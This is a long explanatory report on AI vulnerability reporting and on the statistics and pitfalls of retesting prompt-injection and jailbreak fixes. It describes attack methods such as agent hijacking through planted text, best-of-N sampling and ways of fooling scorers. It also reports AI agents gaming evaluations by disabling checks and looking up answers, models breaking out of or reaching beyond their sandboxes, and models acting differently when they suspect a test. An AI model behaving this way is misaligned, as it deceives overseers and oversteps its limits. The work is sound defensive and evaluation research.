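Outside DEF CON, a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may have to fill in a different form for each company. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models could have the same weakness. In *FLARE-AI*, they cite an earlier paper with the same lead author, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), for the view that AI flaw reporting is not streamlined or interoperable. They designed a common form after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations.

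The reporter first states on the form whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form stops the submission and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise, the reporter fills in up to 30 fields, 6 of them required. The software can then send the same report to several developers, coordinators and databases.

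The experts disagreed about how much to require, with reporters wanting a short form that would not put people off and recipients wanting enough detail to act on. Longpre and colleagues made the steps for reproducing the flaw optional, along with statistical measures and the session identifier, so a valid submission can omit much of what a retest needs. That is reasonable for a first notice, since an ordinary user who sees something alarming shouldn't have to run a hundred trials. But the recipient then has to complete the record before changing the system, because the original behaviour may be impossible to recover afterwards. Longpre and colleagues did not test whether the form leads to more reports or faster handling, and leave this to future research.

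### Plausible but false reports

More fields in a report do not help if the reporter fills them with invented details. The best-known example comes from curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations. Curl is ordinary software, but developers of AI systems receive reports in much the same way. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2025, about 20% of the reports to curl's bug bounty, which paid people for finding vulnerabilities, were low-quality AI text, and only about 5% were valid. In a talk described in *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg, estimated that about one report in six used to be real.

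One report from May 2025 included a proof of concept, a description of the set-up and output from a debugger (a tool for inspecting a running program). The supposedly vulnerable function did not exist in curl, and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg spent far too much time on the report before realising this. He then required reporters to declare any use of AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He also banned reporters, but they could open new accounts, and public shaming did not work well enough either. In January 2026 curl ended the bounty, which had offered $500 to $10,000 for each vulnerability.

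By April the false reports had largely stopped. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg put the share of reports that were confirmed vulnerabilities at 15–16%, back to its 2024 level. Better AI tools are a more likely explanation for the improvement than the end of the rewards, because the number of reports had roughly doubled from its 2025 level and maintainers of many other projects told him of the same trend. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that reports made with AI were typically accurate, though too wordy.

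The maintainers now have too many reports that deserve attention. Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email on November 5, 2026. Each came with a proof of concept, and many came with a suggested patch. The service rated 44 of the 45 vulnerabilities low severity. Stenberg noted in slides from October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), that AI is great at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether they matter for security. Each report takes hours or days to assess, and the better ones take longer.

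A well-written report is no longer a sign of careful work. Ding and colleagues want recipients to treat AI-written claims as hypotheses and test them by running the code. Stenberg (2025) explains in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that the curl team already tests any code that comes with a promising report and questions the reporter. curl's maintainers also ask reporters to explain the problem briefly in their own words, without pasting in long AI-generated text.

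This standard is harder to apply to an AI system. A reporter can invent a chat transcript as easily as a debugger session, and an honestly reported attack that rarely works may fail when the developer first tries it. A developer who rejects every report when the attack fails once will therefore discard some real vulnerabilities. It is safer to look for the original session in the logs and, if it isn't there, to run the attack repeatedly. The DEF CON judges had less reason to worry about invented transcripts because their own software had recorded the sessions.

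### How much to publish, and when

The exact input is just as useful to an attacker as to an honest tester, and publishing it can put other products at risk too. In *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 251 published vulnerabilities in software for building and running AI systems, 232 of which had public details of what triggered the flaw. Starting from published cases, their AI agents found more than 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities in related projects. Attackers can use such disclosures in the same way, but so can maintainers checking their own code.

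The standard compromise in computer security is to tell the developer first and delay publication. Cattell and colleagues give the example of the researchers who extracted training data from ChatGPT, who told OpenAI privately and published after 90 days. The deadline gives the developer time to make a repair and a reason to hurry. This works less well for prompt injection, which may have no complete fix however long publication is delayed.

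Delaying publication also makes independent checks harder when a model runs only on its developer's servers. Cattell and colleagues point out that the problem can no longer be reproduced after the repair. If the researchers publish after that, other people may have to take the original finding on trust unless the developer keeps the old version available for testing.

Partial release gives different readers different amounts of detail. In Longpre and colleagues' system, developers receive the full technical report and incident databases receive only the public information. The public can learn that a product has a weakness without getting instructions for exploiting it. But an outside tester without the exploit cannot repeat the attack, so others have to trust the developer's claim that the fix works. Giving the exploit to an independent tester as well would help, but it could then leak from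 one more place.

A reporter who withholds the attack text can still publish the versions, settings, counts, scoring rule and dates. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the text, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes, would also help. Shaw's manifest includes one for the test set. Readers cannot run the attack until the text is public, but they can then use the hash to confirm that it is the text the reporter tested.

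In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg announced that from October 26 reporters should file low- and medium-severity curl vulnerabilities publicly, and that only high and critical ones would stay private. Over the last few years, more than 90% of submissions were below high severity. The change was a response to overload, and it lets anyone help assess a report or write the public advisory. Secrecy may also give maintainers less time than it used to before someone else finds the same vulnerability. Stenberg thinks someone else would probably have found the 45 vulnerabilities listed in Anthropic's email if curl had not asked for the scan.

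The drawback is that attackers can read about a vulnerability before a fix exists, and they may find a more serious use for it than the maintainers did. This risk is greater when many products share a language model. A prompt injection that spoils a summary in one product could leak a user's files in another, so a developer who adopted curl's rule would have to rate each vulnerability by the product where it could do the most harm.

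## Repeated trials and what a lower success rate shows

An attacker who fails once can usually try again, so a success rate for single attempts can understate the danger. When CAISI tried each of its five hijacking tasks 25 times on the agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

### How success grows with attempts

Suppose every attempt has the same probability *p* of success, and no attempt influences another. The chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one success is

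1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If every attack in CAISI's test had worked 57% of the time, the chance of 25 failures in a row would have been less than one in a billion, so the success rate after 25 attempts would have been almost 100%. The observed rate was 80%, so the chance of success must have differed greatly between tasks. For example, if attacks never succeeded on a fifth of the tasks and succeeded 71% of the time on the rest, the average success rate would be 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. CAISI's results for individual tasks are consistent with such differences. The agent often ran a malicious script but seldom completed the theft of files.

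Tests of newer models show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat takes figures for Opus 4.6 from the model's system card (the developer's report on its tests). In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes results for two models from this summer. The last column of the table applies the formula to the rate for one attempt.

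| Model under attack | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 80% after 25 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a graphical interface without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

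The tests used different attacks and settings, so the table as a whole can't be used to rank the models. In every row the formula predicts too high a success rate, because attacks on easy cases succeed in the first few attempts and attacks on hard ones keep failing. But anyone who saw only the single-attempt rate would underestimate the success of repeated attempts by even more. Against Opus 5, for example, the rate after fifteen attempts was ten times as high as after one.

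Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use these differences to predict the effect of many attempts from the results of fewer. They assume that the success probabilities of different harmful requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under this assumption, the share of requests that resist every attempt shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^−α, where *N* is the number of attempts and α is small when many requests have a probability close to zero. With an α of 0.4, ten times as many attempts would reduce this share to about 40% of what it was. If all requests had the same probability, the share would shrink exponentially. Using 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than 2 percentage points,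 compared with 12 for a simpler method. The prediction applies only to the same kind of attack and the same mix of requests.

### Low rates and persistent attackers

Suppose a fix reduces the success rate of a scammer's message to the email assistant to 2%. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, and emails cost almost nothing to send. The developer can reduce this chance to about 10% by blocking a sender after five messages, at least until the scammer opens another account. But if the scammer sends the message once to each of 10,000 users, at an average success rate of 2%, about 200 of those users would lose their invoices.

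A competition that Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes gives some idea of what persistent attackers can do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models, by planting text in material such as emails, web pages and code. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it.

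Participants succeeded 8,648 times and broke every model. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Despite its low rate, participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes against each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants weren't running out of attacks that worked.

*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) argues that even a 0.5% success rate is a serious risk because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. This overstates the risk because the rate applies only to attacks, and most emails are not attacks. The participants also had advantages that real attackers often lack. They could read the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action they had to make it take, and the organisers had asked companies to turn off their filters.

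The rates may understate what a skilled attacker can do. The total number of attempts included rough drafts that participants never submitted for scoring, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Participants also learned from their failures, so their attempts were not independent and did not have a fixed chance of success. Putting 0.5% into the formula would therefore not give a reliable estimate of how long Opus 4.5 could resist a particular attacker.

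### Why the same attack gives different results

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours the most likely tokens. A single early token can determine whether the reply is a refusal or an answer.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random selection) at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received different verdicts on different runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single test agreed with the result of repeated tests 92.5% of the time. Agreement was 98.7% at temperature zero and 90.3%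 at the highest temperature. The requests used no jailbreak, and the models refused most of them consistently. Results for an attack that works about half the time would vary much more.

Repetition alone can sometimes get past a refusal. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old and small model. When the model answered each request once, their scoring model found no harmful answers. When it answered each request 100 times with the same wording and an ordinary temperature, the scoring model found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. Nobody had established how accurate the scoring model was, so the 50% is a rough figure.

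At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same input should produce the same output, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces the problem to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change a sum. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. Busier servers use larger batches, so other people's traffic can change the reply to an identical request.

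The company asked a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters the same harmless question 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave a physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City. After engineers changed the software so that the batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 replies were identical. The change also slowed the server, which took 42 seconds instead of 26 for the same work in a separate speed test. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics processors can change the output too.

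This kind of variation can turn a refusal into compliance, but apparently not often. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) sent the same prompts to three small models under different batch conditions. A manual review of 63 behaviour changes flagged by an automatic scorer found that only 17 were genuine, which implies a rate of about 0.16% over the whole test. When Kadadekar later reran 55 candidate cases, 22 changed verdict again on a standard server, but none did with software like that of Thinking Machines. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), such variation hardly matters for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but can be significant between 0.2 and 0.8. It is therefore most likely to affect attacks on the borderline between success and failure.

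A tester can remove most of this variation by setting the temperature to zero and using the corrected software. This makes it easier to see whether a particular change to the system altered a reply. But it's a poor way to estimate risk if the product runs at a higher temperature, because an attack that works on one attempt in ten would appear either to work always or never. The success rate should come from the settings that users get. (Scorers can also vary between runs. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, measured success rates 12 to 24 percentage points higher with one verdict than when they required ten harmful verdicts in a row.)

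### How many trials a retest needs

If an attack fails in all 20 trials of a retest, its true success rate could still be about 14%. An attack with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time, and an attack with a higher rate would do so less often. Statisticians call this 14% a one-sided 95% upper bound. After 300 trials without a success, the bound is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates the bound.

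Whether a 1% success rate is low enough depends on the harm and on how often an attacker can try. Nguyen and colleagues point out that 90 independent attempts at 1% each give about a 60% chance of at least one success.

Checking whether the fix had any effect at all takes fewer trials, and the number depends on how often the attack succeeded before the fix. If the fix did not change the success rate, the tester would have less than a 5% chance of seeing the following runs of failed attacks.

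| Success rate before the fix | Failures in a row |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

If an attack used to work half the time, five failures in five trials are reasonable evidence that something changed, but weak evidence of safety, because the upper bound on the success rate is still about 45%. The table also treats the old rate as exact, though in practice it too is estimated from a limited number of trials.

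These calculations require independent trials. A tester who runs three scenarios 100 times each has 300 results, but they support a claim only about those three scenarios. For tests with many scenarios, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends explicit statistical models, which can separate the sources of variation and estimate each test item's difficulty.

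### Comparing rates before and after a fix

Suppose an attack succeeded in 10 of 20 trials before a fix and in 5 of 20 afterwards. The observed rate halved, but this could easily be chance. Fisher's exact test takes the total of 15 successes in 40 trials and calculates how often randomly dividing those trials into two groups of 20 would produce a difference at least this large. This would happen about 19% of the time (a two-sided *p* of 0.19), well above the conventional 5% threshold. The fix may have worked, but the tester needs more trials to find out. With 50 successes in 100 trials before the fix and 25 in 100 afterwards, *p* would be below 0.001.

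A drop from 10 successes in 20 trials to none in 20 would be strong evidence that the success rate had fallen (*p* ≈ 0.0004). The remaining rate could still be as high as 14%, so the same retest can show that a fix had an effect without showing that the effect was large enough.

The trials before the fix should be new, because attacks are usually recorded after they have worked, and some of those successes are lucky. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, including on the models those attacks had originally broken. Many failed on the same model, although nobody had fixed anything. Even for the Claude and GPT models, where reruns did comparatively well, the researchers report only that at least half succeeded. A developer who installed a useless fix and then retried each attack once would have attributed all the failures to the fix. To avoid this, the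 tester can run the old and new versions side by side, alternating between them so that changes on the server affect both.

Both sets of trials also have to measure the same thing. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticise a published comparison between two jailbreak methods with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method counted as successful if a classifier accepted the best of 392 responses, while the second had only one response. If any success among 392 responses is enough, a request with a 1% chance of success per response will succeed 98% of the time. The paper likens the comparison to judging a new treatment by survival after two years and the old one by survival after three.

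The number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attack methods. In a test on GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that one method was less successful than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The choice of attacks also affects the success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 8.5% in the competition but 45% when the organisers used only attacks that had already broken at least one model. A developer who reported the 45% before a fix and the 8.5% after it could claim a large improvement without changing the model.

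Even when two fixes are tested with the same number of attempts, the same average success rate can hide different patterns. Suppose one fix reduces an attack's success rate from 50% to 10% per attempt in each of ten scenarios. An attacker who makes 25 independent attempts still has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once. Another fix removes the weakness from nine scenarios, but the attack always works in the tenth. The average for one attempt is again 10%, and it stays at 10% however often the attacker tries. The second fix is far better if attackers cannot choose the scenario, but nearly useless if they know which one is still vulnerable.

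Chouldechova and colleagues observed a similar effect when they changed the temperature of two Llama 2 models. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% over most of the range, but the rate for the best of 49 responses rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none, and many of these succeeded at least once in 49 responses. A developer who changed the temperature along with a fix and measured only single attempts could therefore miss an increase in risk.

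A useful report gives the results for each scenario, both for one attempt and for as many as a real attacker could make. VentureBeat reports that, for Opus 4.6 using a graphical interface, safeguards reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. The safeguards helped, but a persistent attacker would still have succeeded more often than not. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded, even without the safeguards, so users of either setting would have learned very little from an average over both.

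### What repetition leaves untested

Repeating one exploit measures only that exploit's success rate. If the scammer's message fails in all 300 trials, the tester can put an upper limit of about 1% on its success rate against that version of the email assistant. The limit doesn't cover a reworded message, because the tester didn't try one.

Among the competition's successful attacks, Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 that differed only slightly from one another and together covered 21 scenarios and nine models. A developer could block one of these, rerun it 300 times without a success, and still be vulnerable to the other 62. CAISI's newly developed attacks likewise exposed a weakness that repeating the older attacks, however often, would not have measured.

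Adding more attackers helps, but their skill limits what the test can show. Willison (2026) commented on a public challenge in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts had failed, and warned that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still succeed. By the calculation above, 6,000 failures would put the upper bound on the success rate at 0.05%, but only for further attempts of the same kind, and a more skilled attacker would try something else.

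## Errors in the test that make a fix look effective

The calculations in the last section assume that whenever the test records a failed attack, the assistant resisted it. Suppose the developer of the email assistant installs an ineffective fix, then sends the scammer's message 300 times and records no successes. The test program may have put the message in a folder that the assistant never opens. The test account may have held no invoices, or lacked permission to send mail. The assistant may have forwarded the invoices while the scorer was checking for a different address. Or the fix may have made the assistant crash before it read anything. In each case, the calculated upper bound on the success rate is about 1%, and running more trials would lower it without correcting the error.

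### A benchmark that did not deliver its attacks

In an audit published in September 2026, Shaw found that missing records in a prompt injection benchmark had hidden three other defects. First, the test program planted a scenario's attack only if the text field describing where it belonged matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise it planted nothing and gave no warning, so 39 of the 43 attacks never reached the agent. Those scenarios still ran on the default content in the shared test environment, and the benchmark counted each one as an attack trial.

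The second defect was that the scorer recorded a successful attack whenever the agent used a tool on the attacker's list, whatever it used the tool for. The user's task could require the same tool. For example, an agent has to query a database both to check a list of vendors and to steal their bank details. An agent that ignored the planted instruction and finished its user's task could therefore count as hijacked.

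The third error affected the harmless tasks, which measure how often a defence blocks legitimate work. All the scenarios used the same few emails and files and the same table, so many tasks referred to files that did not exist. The benchmark counted the resulting failures as false rejections by the defence. One sign of this error in the published figures was a high rate of false rejections for the system with no defence, which had no way to reject a task.

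The attack success rates looked believable because the faulty scenarios ran without warnings and could still produce successes. Even an undelivered attack could count as a success, since the agent might use the listed tool for its legitimate task. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had an attack success rate of 62.8% on the benchmark, which is plausible for a model of that size.

Shaw scored the same 258 recorded runs under two rules for what counts as a successful attack. When the rule checked only the tool's name, 56 runs (21.7%) counted as successes. When it also checked what the agent did with the tool, such as the address it sent data to, three runs (1.2%) did. Separating out failures caused by the environment and by models that could not use tools reduced the false-rejection rate from 10.3% to 6.7%.

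On the corrected test, Llama opened the planted text in 41 of 43 scenarios but never followed the instruction, so its attack success rate was zero. The old benchmark had also given another small model, Gemma 4 12B, a false-rejection rate of 100%, which the benchmark's creators attributed to an inability to use tools. But Gemma used tools correctly in all ten simple tasks. Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B failed all ten, and Shaw calls its security unmeasurable because an agent must be able to act to carry out an attack.

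Most of these errors exaggerated the danger, but they could also make a fix look more effective than it was. A developer who tested Llama with the old program, installed a useless fix and retested with the corrected program would have reported a fall from 62.8% to zero. If someone had repaired only the scorer, the success rate would have stayed below 10% for any model, because the undelivered attacks left only four of the 43 able to succeed. The tool-name rule would also count a fix as successful if it disabled database queries altogether, even for legitimate users.

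The audit covers one unnamed benchmark, so it cannot show how common such defects are. The new attacks were also subtler than the single crude attack in the old benchmark. Shaw warns that Llama's score of zero is not evidence that the model is safe, and that a cruder or adaptive attack might still work.

Shaw's replacement program checks every scenario in advance and refuses to run if one is faulty:

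- The place where the attack is to be planted must exist.
- The legitimate task must involve reading it.
- The attacker's goal must be possible with the tools and data in the environment.
- The legitimate task must be possible too.

These checks cannot guarantee that the agent will open the planted text, so the tester still has to confirm in the trace that it did. The ten simple tasks are a further check, which identifies agents that are safe only because they are incapable.

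### Attacks that also fail without the fix

An attack can reach the model and have an achievable goal, yet still be too weak to test a defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran AgentDojo's standard attack on GPT-5 Mini, both undefended and behind each of seven defences, and it never succeeded. A program that kept revising its attacks succeeded in 75% of scenarios against the undefended model, so the model was vulnerable and the standard attack was too weak to reveal it. The standard attack's failures are therefore not evidence that any of the seven defences worked.

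Testers can check whether a fix is what stopped an attack by running the same attack on the unfixed system under the same conditions. For a competition between human attackers, Nasr and colleagues set up each task twice, with and without a defence, and did not tell participants that a defence might be present. On one task, the success rate against GPT-5 was 0.0% with a detector from the company Protect AI in place. The rate was also 0.0% without the detector, so the result is not evidence that the detector worked.

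A fix can make the attacker's task impossible, and running the attack on the unfixed system does not reveal this. In some tasks the attacker had to steal a secret, but the Protect AI detector misclassified the secret as an attack and deleted it before the agent could read it. No attack could then succeed, however vulnerable the agent was. Nasr and colleagues excluded these tasks from the detector's results. Including them would have made the detector look more effective because it deleted secrets that happened to look suspicious, which would not help users whose private data, such as invoices, looks ordinary.

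A fix can also stop attacks by stopping the agent from doing much. The same detector cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%, and cut the standard attack's success rate from 30% to 15%. Since both figures roughly halved, some of the apparent protection may have come from the agent accomplishing less. Testing harmless inputs separately reveals this loss, and Shaw also measures how often the agent completes its legitimate task while under attack. A fix that blocks only the planted instruction is much better than one that also blocks the task, although both have the same attack success rate.

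### Scorers that misread the output

In Shaw's corrected test, a single attack worked on undefended GPT-5.6 Terra. The agent sent the data to the attacker and told its user only that the requested task was complete. A scorer that read the final reply and ignored the tool calls would have recorded the attack as a failure.

Jailbreaks are harder to score, because success depends on the content of the answer. Early studies often counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a reported success rate of 43% for a jailbreak that translated requests to GPT-4 into Scots Gaelic, but got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers. They then had five people rate 1,361 answers to 17 kinds of jailbreak, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Compared with these ratings, scores based on matching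 refusal phrases were too high by 0.48 on average, and they tended to rank less effective jailbreaks above more effective ones. Scores from OpenAI's moderation filter were too low by 0.16 on average.

Souly and colleagues built a scorer that uses a language model to judge whether an answer is a refusal and to rate how specific and convincing it is. A refusal gets zero, and any other answer gets the average of the two ratings. On average, the scores were only 0.01 too high. Few of the jailbreaks worked on the three ordinary models in the study, so the researchers added a model without safety training, which often gave harmful answers. Any check of a scorer needs harmful answers, because a scorer that always reported that the jailbreak had failed would look accurate on refusals alone.

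When testing a fix, missing a successful attack is the more dangerous error. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared four scorers on 596 answers that people had labelled. One was the HarmBench classifier, which was trained for scoring, and the other three were small general-purpose models given a short instruction to act as scorers. Gao also added a refusal sentence before harmful answers that each scorer had correctly identified, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. The second column of the table is calculated from Gao's error rates.

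| Scorer | Answers scored as harmful | Harmful answers missed | Verdicts reversed by an added refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority) | 45% | – | – |
| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 36% | 35% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 83% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3% | 94% | 88% |

A developer who changed scorers between the test and the retest could therefore turn 53% into 3% without changing the model. Using the same scorer both times does not always prevent a false improvement. Suppose half of a model's answers are harmful and a fix only teaches it to apologise before it complies. Phi-3.5-mini would classify about 65% of the harmful answers as harmful before the fix and 40% afterwards, so the measured success rate would fall from 32% to 20%, ignoring false alarms. Two people reviewed 80 of the answers whose verdicts Gao had reversed, and all 80 were still harmful. The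 added refusal also misled one of the reviewers in two cases.

Gao used small models and did not tune their instructions, so these are probably close to the worst results that a careful tester would get. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six published scorers, using the same model for all five that rely on a general-purpose one. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with people on 92.3% of 400 answers and counted 5.8% of the failed jailbreaks as successes. On a harder set with no outright refusals, about a third of the successes reported by the JailbreakBench scorer were failures. JADES's developers also created the first set, which may have favoured it, but JADES did best on the second set as well.

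Even a scorer with few false alarms can miss many successful jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared its scorer with human labels on 600 answers. The scorer agreed with people 89.0% of the time and raised false alarms on 2.3% of failed attempts, but it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. The leaderboard calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in some field. If the misses are spread evenly, a biology jailbreak that always worked would score about 67% and would not be counted as universal.

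On this leaderboard, expert-guided attacks produced ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. The same scorer had detected the earlier ten, so the model's answers probably did change. But finding none is weak evidence that no reliable biology jailbreak remains.

Using several scorers helps less than one might expect, because they can make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) compared four scorers' judgments with human labels and found them only slightly better than chance. The study used only answers that another scorer had flagged as harmful. This left out the many obvious refusals, so the result applies to difficult cases. For some kinds of request, the four scorers were nearly unanimous but often wrong.

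False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a scorer wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success in 100 attempts is 63%. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that samples many answers had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterward. False alarms usually make a system look worse than it is, but a developer who makes fewer attempts in the retest will see fewer false successes and may credit the fix for the drop.

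Nasr and colleagues warn that scorers built on models can also be deliberately fooled. They trained an attacking program to maximise a score, and in a test of one defence it learned to repeat a phrase many times, because language models tend to echo repeated text. The score rose, but the rise was almost no evidence about how well the defence worked. To catch such cases, they checked every attack scored as successful by hand, though this check can't find successes the scorer missed. In their competition, participants could also appeal the automatic scorer's decisions to human judges, and they had good reason to do so when it missed a success.

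Gao recommends that researchers report a scorer's error rates on a human-labelled sample of the same data, and test whether harmless additions to an answer change its verdicts. Gao also recommends multiplying the attack success rate by the share of reported successes that are real, which corrects for false alarms but not for misses. When retesting a fixed system, hand-labelling is most useful for the answers that the scorer recorded as failed attacks, because any successes it missed will be among them.

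### Agents that cheat, and what traces reveal

Developers increasingly use AI agents to find and repair vulnerabilities, but an agent can satisfy a scoring rule without doing either. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes how CAISI searched its old logs for such cases. A language model reviewed the logs, and people confirmed each successful case it reported.

In one benchmark, agents had to exploit a known flaw in a server's software, and the scorer checked for an effect such as the server no longer responding. GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially formatted request that would trap the server in an endless loop, but it overwhelmed the server with random data instead. At least 4.8% of the logs from this benchmark contained a success of this kind. If engineers used such a test to verify a fix, the flood could still bring down the server after they had repaired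 the flaw, and the fix would appear to have failed. If they only limited incoming traffic, the flood would stop working and the flaw would appear fixed while it was still there.

Agents that write repairs can cheat too. CAISI gave o4-mini a program in which an internal check failed under certain conditions. The model disabled the check, and its repair passed the tests. CAISI found that o4-mini had passed five of 498 tasks by removing checks or adding special cases for the tests. Other agents looked up the answers. The model o3 downloaded later versions of software that people had already fixed, and both o3 and GPT-5 found published solutions to hacking challenges. If a developer removed internet access between a test and a retest, attacks that relied on published solutions would stop working even though the target was no more secure.

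Successful cheating was rare outside the server benchmark, at 0.1% to 0.3% of logs, but these figures are lower bounds and the models are now old. Failed attempts were much more common. In the hacking challenges, every model guessed at the secret string on at least one task, but no guess was correct.

Hamin and Edelman recommend reviewing traces, closing the loopholes they reveal and stating in the task what is forbidden. They also want testers using the same benchmark to agree on which tools agents may have. For the server benchmark, closing the loophole means requiring evidence that the agent used the intended flaw.

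Trace review only works if the reviewers look at the right traces. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it thought the model could have had internet access. That search left out a set of relevant transcripts, which contained one of the four incidents. A second search started from 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It would have been far simpler to check, before the first run, whether the test environment could reach an outside address.

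### Models that suspect a test

Even when the test program and scorer work correctly, a model may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". The model sometimes writes that it may be in a test, but in other cases the only sign is in its internal activity.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos is the same underlying model as the generally available Fable, which has stronger safeguards against misuse. Help Net Security reported that month on Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. It also said more often than other recent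 Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

The lower rate could mean that the new model respects such limits everywhere, or that it respects them when it suspects a test. Suppose it never crosses the boundary when it is suspicious and otherwise behaves exactly like Mythos 5. If *s* is the share of scenarios that arouse suspicion, the measured rate is

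(1 − *s*) × 39%

For the measured rate to reach 3.1% without any real improvement, *s* would have to be about 92%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a lower figure from Anthropic's report on the model. In 43% of transcripts from a different set of tests, signs of test awareness in the model's internal activity were connected to a choice it made. If *s* were 43%, the measured rate would still be 22%. Opus 5.5, another Claude model, had a sandbox rate of 3.3% with a lower awareness figure of 36%. Both comparisons suggest that at least part of the improvement is real.

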